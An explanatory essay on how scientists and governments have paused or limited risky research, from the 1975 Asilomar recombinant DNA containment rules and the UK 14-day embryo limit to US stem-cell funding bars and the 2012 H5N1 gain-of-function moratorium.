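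### How the scientists matched containment to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed four levels of containment, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. It also kept a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main physical precautions | Bacteria and carrier DNA |
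|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary strains |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, cabinets for work that produces spray | Existing strains, with safer ones as they become available |
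| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA, or DNA from animal viruses, into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward | Strains with a proven weakness outside the laboratory |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested weak strains |
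| Too high for existing facilities | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, or growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product | Deferred | Deferred |

Physical containment keeps organisms in the building, and biological containment makes those that escape unlikely to survive. If, hypothetically, one bacterium in a million escapes, one in a million of those survives, and the two barriers fail independently, then one bacterium in a trillion does both. With a strain a thousand times less likely to survive, a laboratory could then leak a thousand times more bacteria at the same overall risk. Berg and the other organisers used this kind of trade-off in their recommendations. For example, researchers needed a moderate-risk laboratory to work with purified pieces of harmless viral DNA, but could move to a low-risk one once safer bacteria were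 available.

The risk estimates in the first column were the weak point. The organisers called early estimates "difficult and intuitive" and described the categories as interim. Mammal DNA ranked as riskier than frog DNA, for instance, because mammals seemed more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. The scheme required scientists to start with strict precautions despite this uncertainty and revise them as evidence came in.

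### From provisional rules to tests of the hazard

The day after Asilomar, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Singer wrote in 1976 that the committee spent a year and a half on permanent guidelines, which the NIH announced on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Under the NIH system, physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a specially built one where staff wore protective equipment such as full-body suits.

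At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to comply, but the guidelines were not law, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained. A company that paid for its own research could ignore them.

Meanwhile, evidence about the hazard was accumulating. At Asilomar, Anderson and another British scientist had already presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts concluded that K-12 posed no serious risk of becoming a dangerous epidemic strain. By February 1978, Berg counted more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA with no sign of harm to people or the environment.

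That record was reassuring, but it came from researchers who had been taking precautions, so it couldn't show what would happen if the precautions failed. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH tested this more directly by deliberately exposing animals. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a trace of it would be detectable. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put the virus's complete DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected others with them, then looked for antibodies that would reveal an infection.

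The bacteria infected none of the mice. In related experiments, the team put polyoma DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. When this virus carried two copies of the DNA joined end to end, it could infect mice when injected, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

This was close to the experiment that had alarmed Pollack, with mice in place of people. Gut bacteria carrying a tumour virus turned out to spread it very poorly. But the team had tested only one virus in one kind of bacterium, and the result with the double copy showed that the arrangement of the DNA mattered. The findings therefore did not establish that all spliced organisms were safe.

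The NIH first loosened its rules in late 1978, a few months before the polyoma team published its results, so that decision rested largely on expert judgement and an uneventful record. In January 1980 the agency moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations reports that the guidelines became non-mandatory in 1981, but the Congressional Research Service still described them in 1982 as enforceable against federally funded researchers, and Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that they still governed the work.

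### Cambridge and its citizen review board

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, intervened in Harvard's plan to build a containment laboratory for gene splicing. The mayor, Al Vellucci, who often fought with Harvard, warned of incurable diseases and monsters. The city council's first hearing, held the day the NIH announced its guidelines, lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of local residents.

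The board's members included a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist. They visited laboratories at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard more than a hundred hours of testimony, and held a debate between two Nobel laureates, David Baltimore, who supported the research, and George Wald, who opposed it. They recommended that the research go ahead. Cambridge then passed the first city law on recombinant DNA, which essentially made the NIH guidelines local law.

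The residents on the board studied the question for months and reached much the same answer as the specialists. This is evidence against the fear that a public body would forbid what it didn't understand, and evidence that the specialists' rules could be defended to people with no career at stake. But the board had the NIH guidelines to work from, and might have found the task much harder without them.

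The law did not drive research away. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (LeMoult, 2026) reports that people now see the hearings as a model of public participation in science.

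### Was the halt a success?

Many scientists remember Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves responsibly. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, says other people remember it either as a needless disruption of science or as an elite's attempt to escape regulation (Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

By 1977 Watson was calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and later evidence suggests that most of the work had been safe. But the signatories could not have known that in 1974, and their halt held up little research, since it lasted seven months and covered a small set of experiments. The rules that followed caused more delay, because they stayed strict until the end of 1978 and forced some researchers to wait for scarce high-containment laboratories. Some of that delay may have been avoidable. Fredrickson describes a common complaint that the Asilomar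 meeting never properly considered how unlikely the K-12 strain of E. coli was to become dangerous, and Anderson blamed a shortage of participants who understood infectious disease.

Asilomar also failed to keep politicians out. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission with a majority of nonscientists to license laboratories. Kennedy gave up the bill after scientists opposed it. Berg spent years opposing such measures and called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous". Baltimore still thought things would have been much worse without the moratorium, which is plausible but impossible to check.

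Not everyone obeyed the rules once money was at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Yi writes that scientists at Boyer's university broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

### What the organisers left out

The organisers limited the agenda to accidental harm, leaving out weapons, the genetic modification of people, and who should control the technology. Science for the People, an activist group whose members included molecular biologists, sent the meeting an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

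Biological weapons seemed to need less attention because many countries had signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Some governments later turned out to have violated it. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that participants would have understood the threat better if Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against such weapons, had attended the meeting.

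Mertz was already worried about human modification before Pollack telephoned Berg. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended the meeting, complained that year that nobody had explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications, in remarks quoted by Inf'OGM (2025), a French advocacy site. Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, had told the participants that they were "not competent" to weigh risks against benefits, because that was a decision for society.

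Later critics have developed this into an argument about democracy. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, summarise the scholar Ben Hurlbut's view that technologies should be shaped by shared ideas of the public good, not just by the people who stand to profit from them. On this view, the scientists at Asilomar not only answered a safety question but also decided that safety was the question to ask, which left the public to react to choices already made. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, have called for new global institutions to bring more varied views into such decisions.

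Berg defended the narrow agenda by arguing that the meeting succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could address. The record gives this some support. Even with that agenda, the participants barely finished in time, and some voted on wording they had not seen. A group of molecular biologists had no special authority on human modification, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing on it before the meeting ended.

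But this only justifies leaving those subjects out of that meeting. It doesn't explain why no other body took them up, or why the organisers chose nearly all the participants from the field whose research was in question. The historian Sheldon Krimsky suggested modest changes, such as asking health organisations to nominate experts in infectious disease and inviting groups concerned with workers' health. These changes would have kept the agenda on safety and might have improved the answers. Krimsky conceded that the organisers could have lost control of the issues if the process had been more open.

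### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 Campos and others held a meeting at Asilomar with a much wider agenda. More than 300 people attended, including social scientists, policymakers, artists and 60 younger "next-generation leaders". They discussed pathogens and weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the future of biotechnology.

Over the next three months, participants drafted 27 separate "entreaties" rather than a single conclusion, each supported by at least a tenth of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. One condemned biological weapons, the subject left out in 1975. Another proposed levels of access to biological data for AI models, based on the old levels of containment. Participants had discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained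 on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user had added the data back and posted the result online.

Scientists in 1975 were waiting to restart their experiments, while nobody's work depended on the outcome of the 2025 meeting. Because of this difference, comparing the two meetings does not establish that a broad agenda prevents agreement. Despite the wider guest list in 2025, campaigners and academics in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) disputed the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals the meeting might produce.

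### Why this halt was short

The Berg letter stopped very little, and most biologists could tell from its two categories whether they had to stop. But *Nature* accidentally dropped a word when it printed the letter, and Anderson read the letter as banning research that had been going on for years. If researchers keep having to ask whether a halt covers their project, the halt isn't defined well enough.

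The halt could also end before scientists knew how hazardous the work was, because containment was an acceptable substitute for an answer. Scientists could weaken the bacteria and physically confine them, but containment would not have worked for a dangerous method that anyone could read about. When supporters of a halt cannot name a safeguard that would let some work resume, they should expect to wait for a full answer, which may take years.

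Berg's committee had asked for a meeting within months and for a programme of hazard research. The meeting took place on time, with NIH money, and its chair insisted on a decision by noon on the last day. The hazard research took much longer, and strict rules stayed in place in the meantime. A halt is likely to drag on if it has no review date, or if nobody has both the funding and the responsibility to study the danger.

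It also helped that only a few laboratories could do the work, that most depended on public funds, and that several of the people best placed to do the forbidden experiments had signed the letter. Usually nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does, a difficulty that Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, says AI companies now face. The most obvious sign of trouble for a halt is a capable laboratory that has not joined and doesn't need money from anyone who has. The conditions that helped in the 1970s are uncommon. Pollack and Cobb count only one later case of scientists agreeing to hold off from dangerous experiments, the bird-flu moratorium that began in 2012.

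Most of the scientists at Asilomar also wanted the research to continue if it was safe. Ethan Signer, a biologist who had taught Mertz, did not share that aim. On television with Berg in 1977, he said the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". No result from the polyoma mouse experiments could have settled that question, and halting research to measure a hazard is unlikely to satisfy people who cannot name a finding that would change their minds.

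## Setting a limit when study cannot settle the question: embryos and stem cells

Scientists could test the gene-splicing hazard by feeding altered bacteria to mice and looking for infection, but no comparable test can show whether a human embryo in a dish has a claim not to be destroyed. Britain faced that question after 1978, when Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Clinics often fertilised more eggs than they transferred to the womb, and scientists wanted to study the embryos left over. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on what the law should allow.

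### What the Warnock committee recommended

The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) considers how it is right to treat a human embryo, without saying when life or personhood begins. The committee thought questions about when life or personhood begins looked factual but were "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". A committee can decide how to treat an embryo without first agreeing on what an embryo is.

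The members agreed that the embryo should have a special status in law, though not the status of a child or an adult. A majority concluded that research could continue under strict controls. Scientists would need a licence for each project and have to show that they could not achieve its purpose with animals or by other means. Unlicensed use of an embryo would be a crime, and so would keeping one alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Nobody could transfer an embryo to a woman after using it for research.

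The bodies that gave evidence had proposed a range of limits:

| Latest day for research | What happens in the embryo around then | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | It begins to implant in the womb | Some groups that gave evidence |
| 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | The primitive streak is about to appear | British Medical Association |
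| 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close | Some of those who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The primitive streak is a heap of cells that forms at one end of the embryo around the fifteenth day and shows where the body's axis will run. Occasionally two streaks form, and identical twins result. After this stage an embryo can no longer split into twins, so the committee treated the streak as the start of the embryo's development as an individual.

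Seven of the sixteen members dissented from some part of this. Three opposed all embryo research. The other four accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. They argued that it is inconsistent to give the embryo a special status and then create one with no chance of implantation. The majority replied that neither kind of embryo would ever reach a womb, so its origin made no difference. They also pointed out that researchers can't study fertilisation without sometimes creating an embryo.

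### From the report to the 1990 Act

The proposals came close to failing. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but it ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients' groups spent the next five years making the case for research, and in April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow it.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 put the limit into law. A laboratory must stop growing an embryo when the primitive streak appears or 14 days after fertilisation, whichever comes first. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license clinics and research projects.

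This arrangement let Parliament respond to new science without reopening the whole dispute. In 1998 American researchers first grew human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body. Extracting them normally destroys an embryo about five days old. The 1990 Act allowed research mainly on infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease, so in 2001 Parliament also allowed research on serious diseases in general, while keeping the 14-day limit.

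### Whether 14 days was a moral finding

The Warnock committee's report describes embryo development as a continuous process in which no stage is more important than another. The members nevertheless thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) explains that they took account of both the capacity for pain and the emergence of a single individual, but did not present day 14 as the point at which moral status begins.

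Neither consideration leads to exactly 14 days. An embryo can't feel pain until much later, so concern about pain alone would allow a longer limit. The argument from twinning fits the date better, but the possibility of twins does not prove that no individual exists beforehand. A flatworm that can be cut in two is still one flatworm before the cut. And someone who accepts that an individual exists from day 15 could still ask why a being with no nervous system should have strong protection.

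BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) reports that Warnock admitted the 14-day limit was arbitrary, though not in the sense that the committee "drew it out of a hat". She defended using a number by saying that "everyone can count up to 14" and everyone can keep records. An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's logbook much more easily than a moral property.

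The limit was therefore a compromise, and moral reasons helped to narrow the range of acceptable dates. It suits people who think an embryo's claims grow as it develops, because it allows research when those claims are weakest. But for someone who believes an embryo has a full right to life from fertilisation, destroying it on day 5 is as wrong as on day 15. The three members who opposed all research gained licensing and criminal penalties, but nothing that would stop researchers from destroying embryos. A limit can win a vote and keep public trust without persuading the people most opposed to the work.

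### When laboratories reached the limit

In 1990 no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for more than five or six days. The 14-day limit did not restrict researchers until 2016, when teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for nearly two weeks and destroyed them as the limit approached.

Calls for change began at once. John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, argued for a 21-day limit, as BioEdge reported. By then the 14-day limit was law in more than a dozen countries, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, held a workshop in December 2016 and found little reason to expect rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer.

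Supporters of a longer limit point to a gap in what embryologists can observe. From about day 28, they can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or abortion, although it is scarce. They have almost no tissue from between days 14 and 28, when the heart and nervous system begin to form. Research on this period might help explain miscarriages and conditions such as spina bifida, in which the neural tube fails to close. Bristows' *Human embryo research* explains that the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit for these reasons.

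Extending the 14-day rule raises scientific doubts as well as moral ones. The Nuffield Council's 2025 briefing cites *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (Blackshaw and Rodger, 2021) on whether an embryo in a dish would develop after 14 days as it does in the womb. If it would not, researchers could use more embryos and learn less than they hoped. The briefing also notes that research on the second week of development is still at an early stage, since it became possible only in 2016.

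### The stem-cell society's move to case-by-case review

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the main professional society in the field, used to list culturing human embryos beyond 14 days among the experiments that nobody should do. It removed that entry in its 2021 guidelines without setting a new limit. The society asked national academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions about longer culture. Where the public broadly supported it and the law allowed it, a specialised committee could review each proposal. The committee would ask whether the scientific aim justified the extra days and whether the researchers planned to use as few embryos as possible.

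This changed nothing in Britain, because a professional guideline can't override a statute. It mattered more in countries such as the United States, where no federal law limits how long a privately funded laboratory may grow an embryo. The old guideline had been one of the few restraints on such work there. Case-by-case review can suit each project better than a fixed limit, but it depends on the committee's judgement, and outsiders can't know in advance what the committee will refuse.

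Embryo models, which researchers make from stem cells and which imitate parts of early development, have created a different problem for a limit in days. Warnock's argument that everyone can count to 14 does not help here, because no egg is fertilised and so there is no obvious day from which to count. Some models also begin at a stage that a real embryo takes a week or more to reach.

The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines required specialised review only for "integrated" models, which include the supporting tissues as well as the embryo itself. In 2025 the society dropped that distinction. It now expects every three-dimensional model to have a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. It also forbids placing a model in a human or animal womb, or growing one in the laboratory until it might survive as a baby. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical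 SCBEM innovation*, the Nuffield Council has called for similar British legislation, including a ban on developing models that can feel pain.

The Nuffield Council thinks models are unlikely ever to replace embryo research, so they are unlikely to let scientists avoid the dispute over embryos. Scientists have to compare a model with real embryos to find out whether it is accurate. To model an embryo at day 25, for example, they will at some point need reliable data from day 25.

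### The proposals for 28 and 30 days

In 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the limit, and its board favoured 28 days. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said that the embryo's special status would remain a guiding principle because the embryo's potential sets it apart from all other human tissue. Marsden (2026) reports in *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research* that the recommendation prompted an 18-month review by the Nuffield Council.

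On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) announced that it had found a strong case for a legal maximum of 30 days, under strict conditions. Applicants who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence. For example, a team that needed 19 days could be held to 19.

The extra two days are meant to improve the chances of observing the last stage of neural tube closure, according to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the review. The working group also considered a limit of 56 days, the usual boundary between embryo and fetus, by which time most major organs have formed, but found less public support for it. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem-cell biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, said that 30 days was still long before an embryo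 could feel pain, but that 56 days was not so far from that point.

Only Parliament can change the limit, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

### What the public dialogue found

The Nuffield Council ran its public dialogue with Sciencewise, a British programme that helps policymakers consult the public. The polling company Ipsos carried it out with two partners, and an independent group oversaw it. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes the dialogue's two parts. In the first, local organisations helped 129 people from 21 groups discuss the subject. The participants included people whom researchers often overlook and people with relevant personal experience.

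The second part was a citizens' summit of around 100 people who broadly reflected the British population. They met six times in February and March 2026, four times online and twice in Birmingham. They heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith, and considered whether to keep the 14-day limit, choose a new fixed limit, or have no fixed limit and decide case by case.

Most participants supported a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where it should be. They wanted research to have a clear scientific justification or public benefit, and to stop before an embryo could feel pain. They also wanted strong oversight, better information for people who donate embryos, and rules that could be changed in light of new evidence, especially about when sentience begins.

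The organisers did not ask anyone to vote. This gave people room to explain their reasons, but left no measure of what share of them would accept 30 days. The finding of lower support for 56 days is also a judgement based on the discussions. The dialogue is good evidence that people want a fixed limit, but much weaker evidence for any particular number.

It is also fair to ask how independent the final recommendation was of the people who wanted it. During the review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics said it did not aim to advocate a particular outcome. A grant from Wellcome, a large funder of medical research, paid for the review, according to the Council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule project FAQs*. These facts explain why critics have looked closely at how the Council reached its conclusion, but they do not show that the conclusion is wrong.

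### Whether a limit that moves was ever a limit

Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, made this criticism most sharply in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. When Parliament adopted the limit, scientists could not yet grow embryos to day 14. Once they could go further, they began to ask for an extension. Smajdor suggested that the rule may always have been a symbol that some things were off limits to scientists, rather than a moral constraint.

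Smajdor also distrusted the promised benefits, because the public hears about them from scientists, who have the most to gain from a change, and because early promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-Day Rule Public Dialogue Oversight Group Minutes* (2025) list other ways of studying development among the topics for the summit's presentations, so the participants, at least, did not hear only the case for using embryos. But the benefits remain speculative, because nobody has done the research.

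Ben Hurlbut, who also criticized Asilomar over who gets to define the question, objects to a longer limit on principle. According to 许, Hurlbut accepts that experiments beyond 14 days would probably yield discoveries, but says that this does not justify abolishing an ethical boundary. Destroying groups of neurons in a living person's brain would also yield medical knowledge, and we forbid it even if the person consents. The Christian Institute, a campaigning charity, called the push for a longer limit a moral outrage.

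One reply is that Hurlbut's comparison assumes what is in dispute. Everyone agrees that an adult can be wronged, but people disagree about whether an embryo can, which is why the limit exists. Since the Warnock committee never said that moral status begins on day 14, Parliament could choose day 30 without contradicting the committee. Smajdor's history also leaves out the last ten years. The limit restricted no research when Parliament adopted it, but laboratories have probably been able to grow embryos past day 14 since 2016, and British researchers who wanted to do so have had to stop.

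The reply is less convincing as a defence of how the limit might change. If the only argument for 30 days is that longer culture has become possible and would be useful, the same argument could later be used to extend the limit beyond 30 days. The Nuffield Council has a better argument. Donated tissue becomes available from about day 28, so the scientific need is greatest before then, and 30 days is well before the point at which pain might be possible. Those reasons would give much less support to an extension to 56 days.

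*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a 2025 commentary in a bioethics journal, credits the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the trust it has fostered, and urges caution about changing it. A limit can probably survive one change if Parliament explains which facts justified the change and which would justify another. The summit's participants suggested a useful test when they asked for rules that respond to evidence about sentience. Such evidence could require a shorter limit as well as permit a longer one. If only researchers' requests can change the limit, Smajdor's description of it will be hard to dispute.

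### The American funding bar

The United States has never had a national working limit on embryo research. Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey–Wicker amendment to the health department's annual budget. It forbids the department to pay for creating human embryos for research, or for research that destroys them or exposes them to more than a very small risk. It does not restrict privately funded research, and James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin used private money to grow the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998.

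It was then unclear whether the amendment covered research on the cells themselves. In 1999 the health department's lawyers concluded that stem cells are not embryos. On their reading, the government could not pay for extracting the cells, but it could pay for research on cells extracted without its money. A stem-cell line is a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory, so one destroyed embryo can supply many researchers for years.

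On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush narrowed this policy to allow federal funding only for research on lines that already existed. Bush reasoned that the embryos used to create those lines were already dead, and that paying for research on newer lines would encourage people to destroy more embryos. Officials at first counted more than 60 eligible lines, but only 21 ever became available to researchers.

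Under the 2001 funding bar, Americans who thought embryo research was killing did not have to pay for new lines through federal taxes, but private laboratories could still create as many as they liked. Harvard researchers used private funds to produce 17 new lines by 2004, and in the same year California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. Laboratories with both federal and other funding had to keep the newer lines away from anything that federal grants had paid for, and some bought duplicate equipment. In Britain, by contrast, taxpayers who object to embryo research have to help pay for it, but every laboratory has to obey the limit.

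A funding ban can also leave private work without public oversight. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, tried to fill that gap in 2005 with voluntary guidelines. The Academies asked each institution to set up an oversight committee for embryonic stem-cell research, with members from science, ethics, law and the general public, and to limit embryo culture to 14 days. Many universities adopted the guidelines, though no federal law required it.

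Congress voted in 2006 and 2007 to fund research on newer lines, and Bush vetoed both bills. In March 2009 President Obama removed the cut-off date. The NIH then set up a registry of approved lines, which had to come from embryos left over from fertility treatment and donated with informed consent. Because the Dickey–Wicker amendment remained in force, federal money still could not pay for extracting the cells. Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells sued, arguing that the amendment also barred funding for research on the cells. A judge stopped the funding in August 2010, an appeals court soon let it resume, and the government eventually won the case.

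### What the 2001 bar cost

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) gives the most careful estimate of the bar's effect on research. This required estimating how many papers American scientists would have published without the bar. Counting American papers before and after 2001 would not have been enough, because the field was new and growing quickly everywhere.

Scientists who build on a discovery usually cite the paper that announced it, so the economists used citations to track who was working in the field and where. They compared American and foreign citations to important early papers on human embryonic stem cells before and after the policy, and did the same for papers in other fields, which the policy did not affect. If Americans fell behind only in stem-cell research, the policy was the likely cause. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

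After the 2001 policy, American scientists published 35 to 40% fewer papers on human embryonic stem cells than expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American output then recovered. Scientists at elite American universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery.

Other studies also found a lag. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found that the American share of papers fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. That drop could reflect the bar, faster growth abroad, or both. *Identifying under- and overperforming countries in research related to human embryonic stem cells* (Levine, 2008) compared each country's output with its output in similar fields. The United States produced less stem-cell research than expected, while Britain was among the countries that produced more.

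These results suggest that the bar slowed American research for a few years and changed who did it. Well-connected scientists could find private money or a partner overseas, while those at less wealthy institutions had fewer ways around the restriction. But the studies count papers, so they don't show whether the bar delayed any treatments. They also can't show how much of the early lag came from lack of money and how much from uncertainty about the next year's rules.

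The recovery would disappoint opponents of the research who wanted fewer embryos destroyed, because private and foreign laboratories made new lines anyway. But those who objected mainly to paying for it got what they wanted from the bar, whatever happened to the number of papers.

### Whether the bar hastened reprogrammed cells

Some supporters of the 2001 bar credit it with a better way to obtain stem cells, one that does not require embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 Yamanaka's team and Thomson's team in Wisconsin each reported doing something similar with human cells. Scientists call the results induced pluripotent stem cells. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that month that the discovery had vindicated Bush.

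The bar could have hastened the discovery only by directing people or money towards reprogramming sooner than they would otherwise have gone. This may have happened in Wisconsin. American officials encouraged research on alternatives, and in 2005 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised Bush, included reprogramming among four possible ways to obtain such cells without destroying embryos.

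But the decisive step happened in Japan, with mouse cells and Japanese funding, so the American bar did not apply to it. Yamanaka has said that looking at an embryo through a microscope made him want to find another way, because he saw so little difference between it and his daughters. This supports the weaker claim that moral concern about embryos can inspire useful research, but Yamanaka felt that concern without needing an American funding policy. Japan's own strict rules on human embryonic stem cells may have made an alternative more appealing, but they are not evidence for the American bar.

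The discovery also depended on embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka and Takahashi chose their 24 candidate genes largely from those thought to matter in mouse embryonic stem cells, then narrowed the list to four. To show that reprogramming worked in human cells, both teams had to compare their cells with human embryonic stem cells. Thomson, who had worked on both kinds of stem cell, and Alan Leshner argued in the *Washington Post* in December 2007 that the new method did not vindicate the bar and that research on embryonic cells had to continue.

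Later research supports the same conclusion. *Democracy derived?* (Scott, McCormick and colleagues, 2011) found that well over half of the 2010 papers on reprogrammed cells also used embryonic stem cells. Scientists were still judging the new cells against the older ones. The bar may have made some Americans more interested in alternatives, but this evidence gives little reason to think that it hastened the discovery. It could even have delayed it somewhat by slowing research on the cells that reprogramming had to imitate.

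### The 2026 registry pause

The same argument about alternatives has returned to American policy. In January 2026 the NIH paused new entries to its registry of embryonic stem-cell lines and ended its support for research with fetal tissue from elective abortions. It also said it would ask for comments on whether newer techniques could reduce or replace the use of embryonic stem cells.

Federally funded scientists can use only lines on the registry, so while the pause lasts, it affects new lines much as Bush's cut-off date did. The immediate harm to research is probably smaller. The 2001 cut-off left researchers with 21 lines, whereas the registry had grown to several hundred by 2026, and reprogrammed cells can now be used for many purposes that once required embryonic ones. The pause will most affect scientists who need an unregistered line, such as one with a rare disease mutation or one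 that meets newer standards for use in patients.

Experiments can measure how useful the alternatives are, but not the embryo's moral status. Researchers can test whether reprogrammed cells make heart muscle as good as that from embryonic cells, or carry more mutations, and the answer may vary by use. If the alternatives worked well, the case for creating new embryonic lines would weaken, since even people who give the embryo only modest moral weight would have less reason to destroy one. Opponents who consider destroying embryos to be killing would want the pause to continue even if the alternatives worked poorly, because that result would not show that the destruction is acceptable.

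## Weighing the danger and defining what is stopped: gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism new or stronger properties. Much of this research is routine, such as breeding a flu strain that grows fast enough for vaccine production. The dispute is about experiments that could enable a pathogen to cause a pandemic. Nobody has found a boundary for these experiments as simple as the 14-day limit for embryos, which an inspector can check in a logbook. Scientists or the American government have halted some of the disputed experiments three times since 2012, with a different boundary each time. In July 2026 the government turned the latest halt into a funding bar with no end date.

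### The ferret experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from infected birds. It did not spread between people, but health officials feared that a mutation might allow it to. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the teams were looking for genetic changes that health officials could then watch for in wild viruses.

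*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the US government had no general policy on research that might create pandemic pathogens. Both teams had finished their experiments by the time officials took up the matter in late 2011, so the only decision left was whether to publish. They asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on dual-use research, to review the two papers.

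The board had no power to block publication. It first recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the papers without the details that would most help someone to misuse them. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and recommended full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The split over the second paper was an early sign of how hard these judgements would be. Both papers came out in full that year.

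### The voluntary moratorium

In January 2012, while the board's first recommendation stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on research that could make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets. The terms covered one virus and one property, so a flu researcher could tell at once whether a project fell within them.

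As in 1974, the scientists best placed to do the suspended work had signed the moratorium. But the Berg letter questioned whether gene splicing was safe, while the flu researchers' statement defended the safety and importance of the experiments it suspended. The researchers wanted time for public debate and for governments to decide on rules. The moratorium lasted a year. When they ended it in January 2013, they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting.

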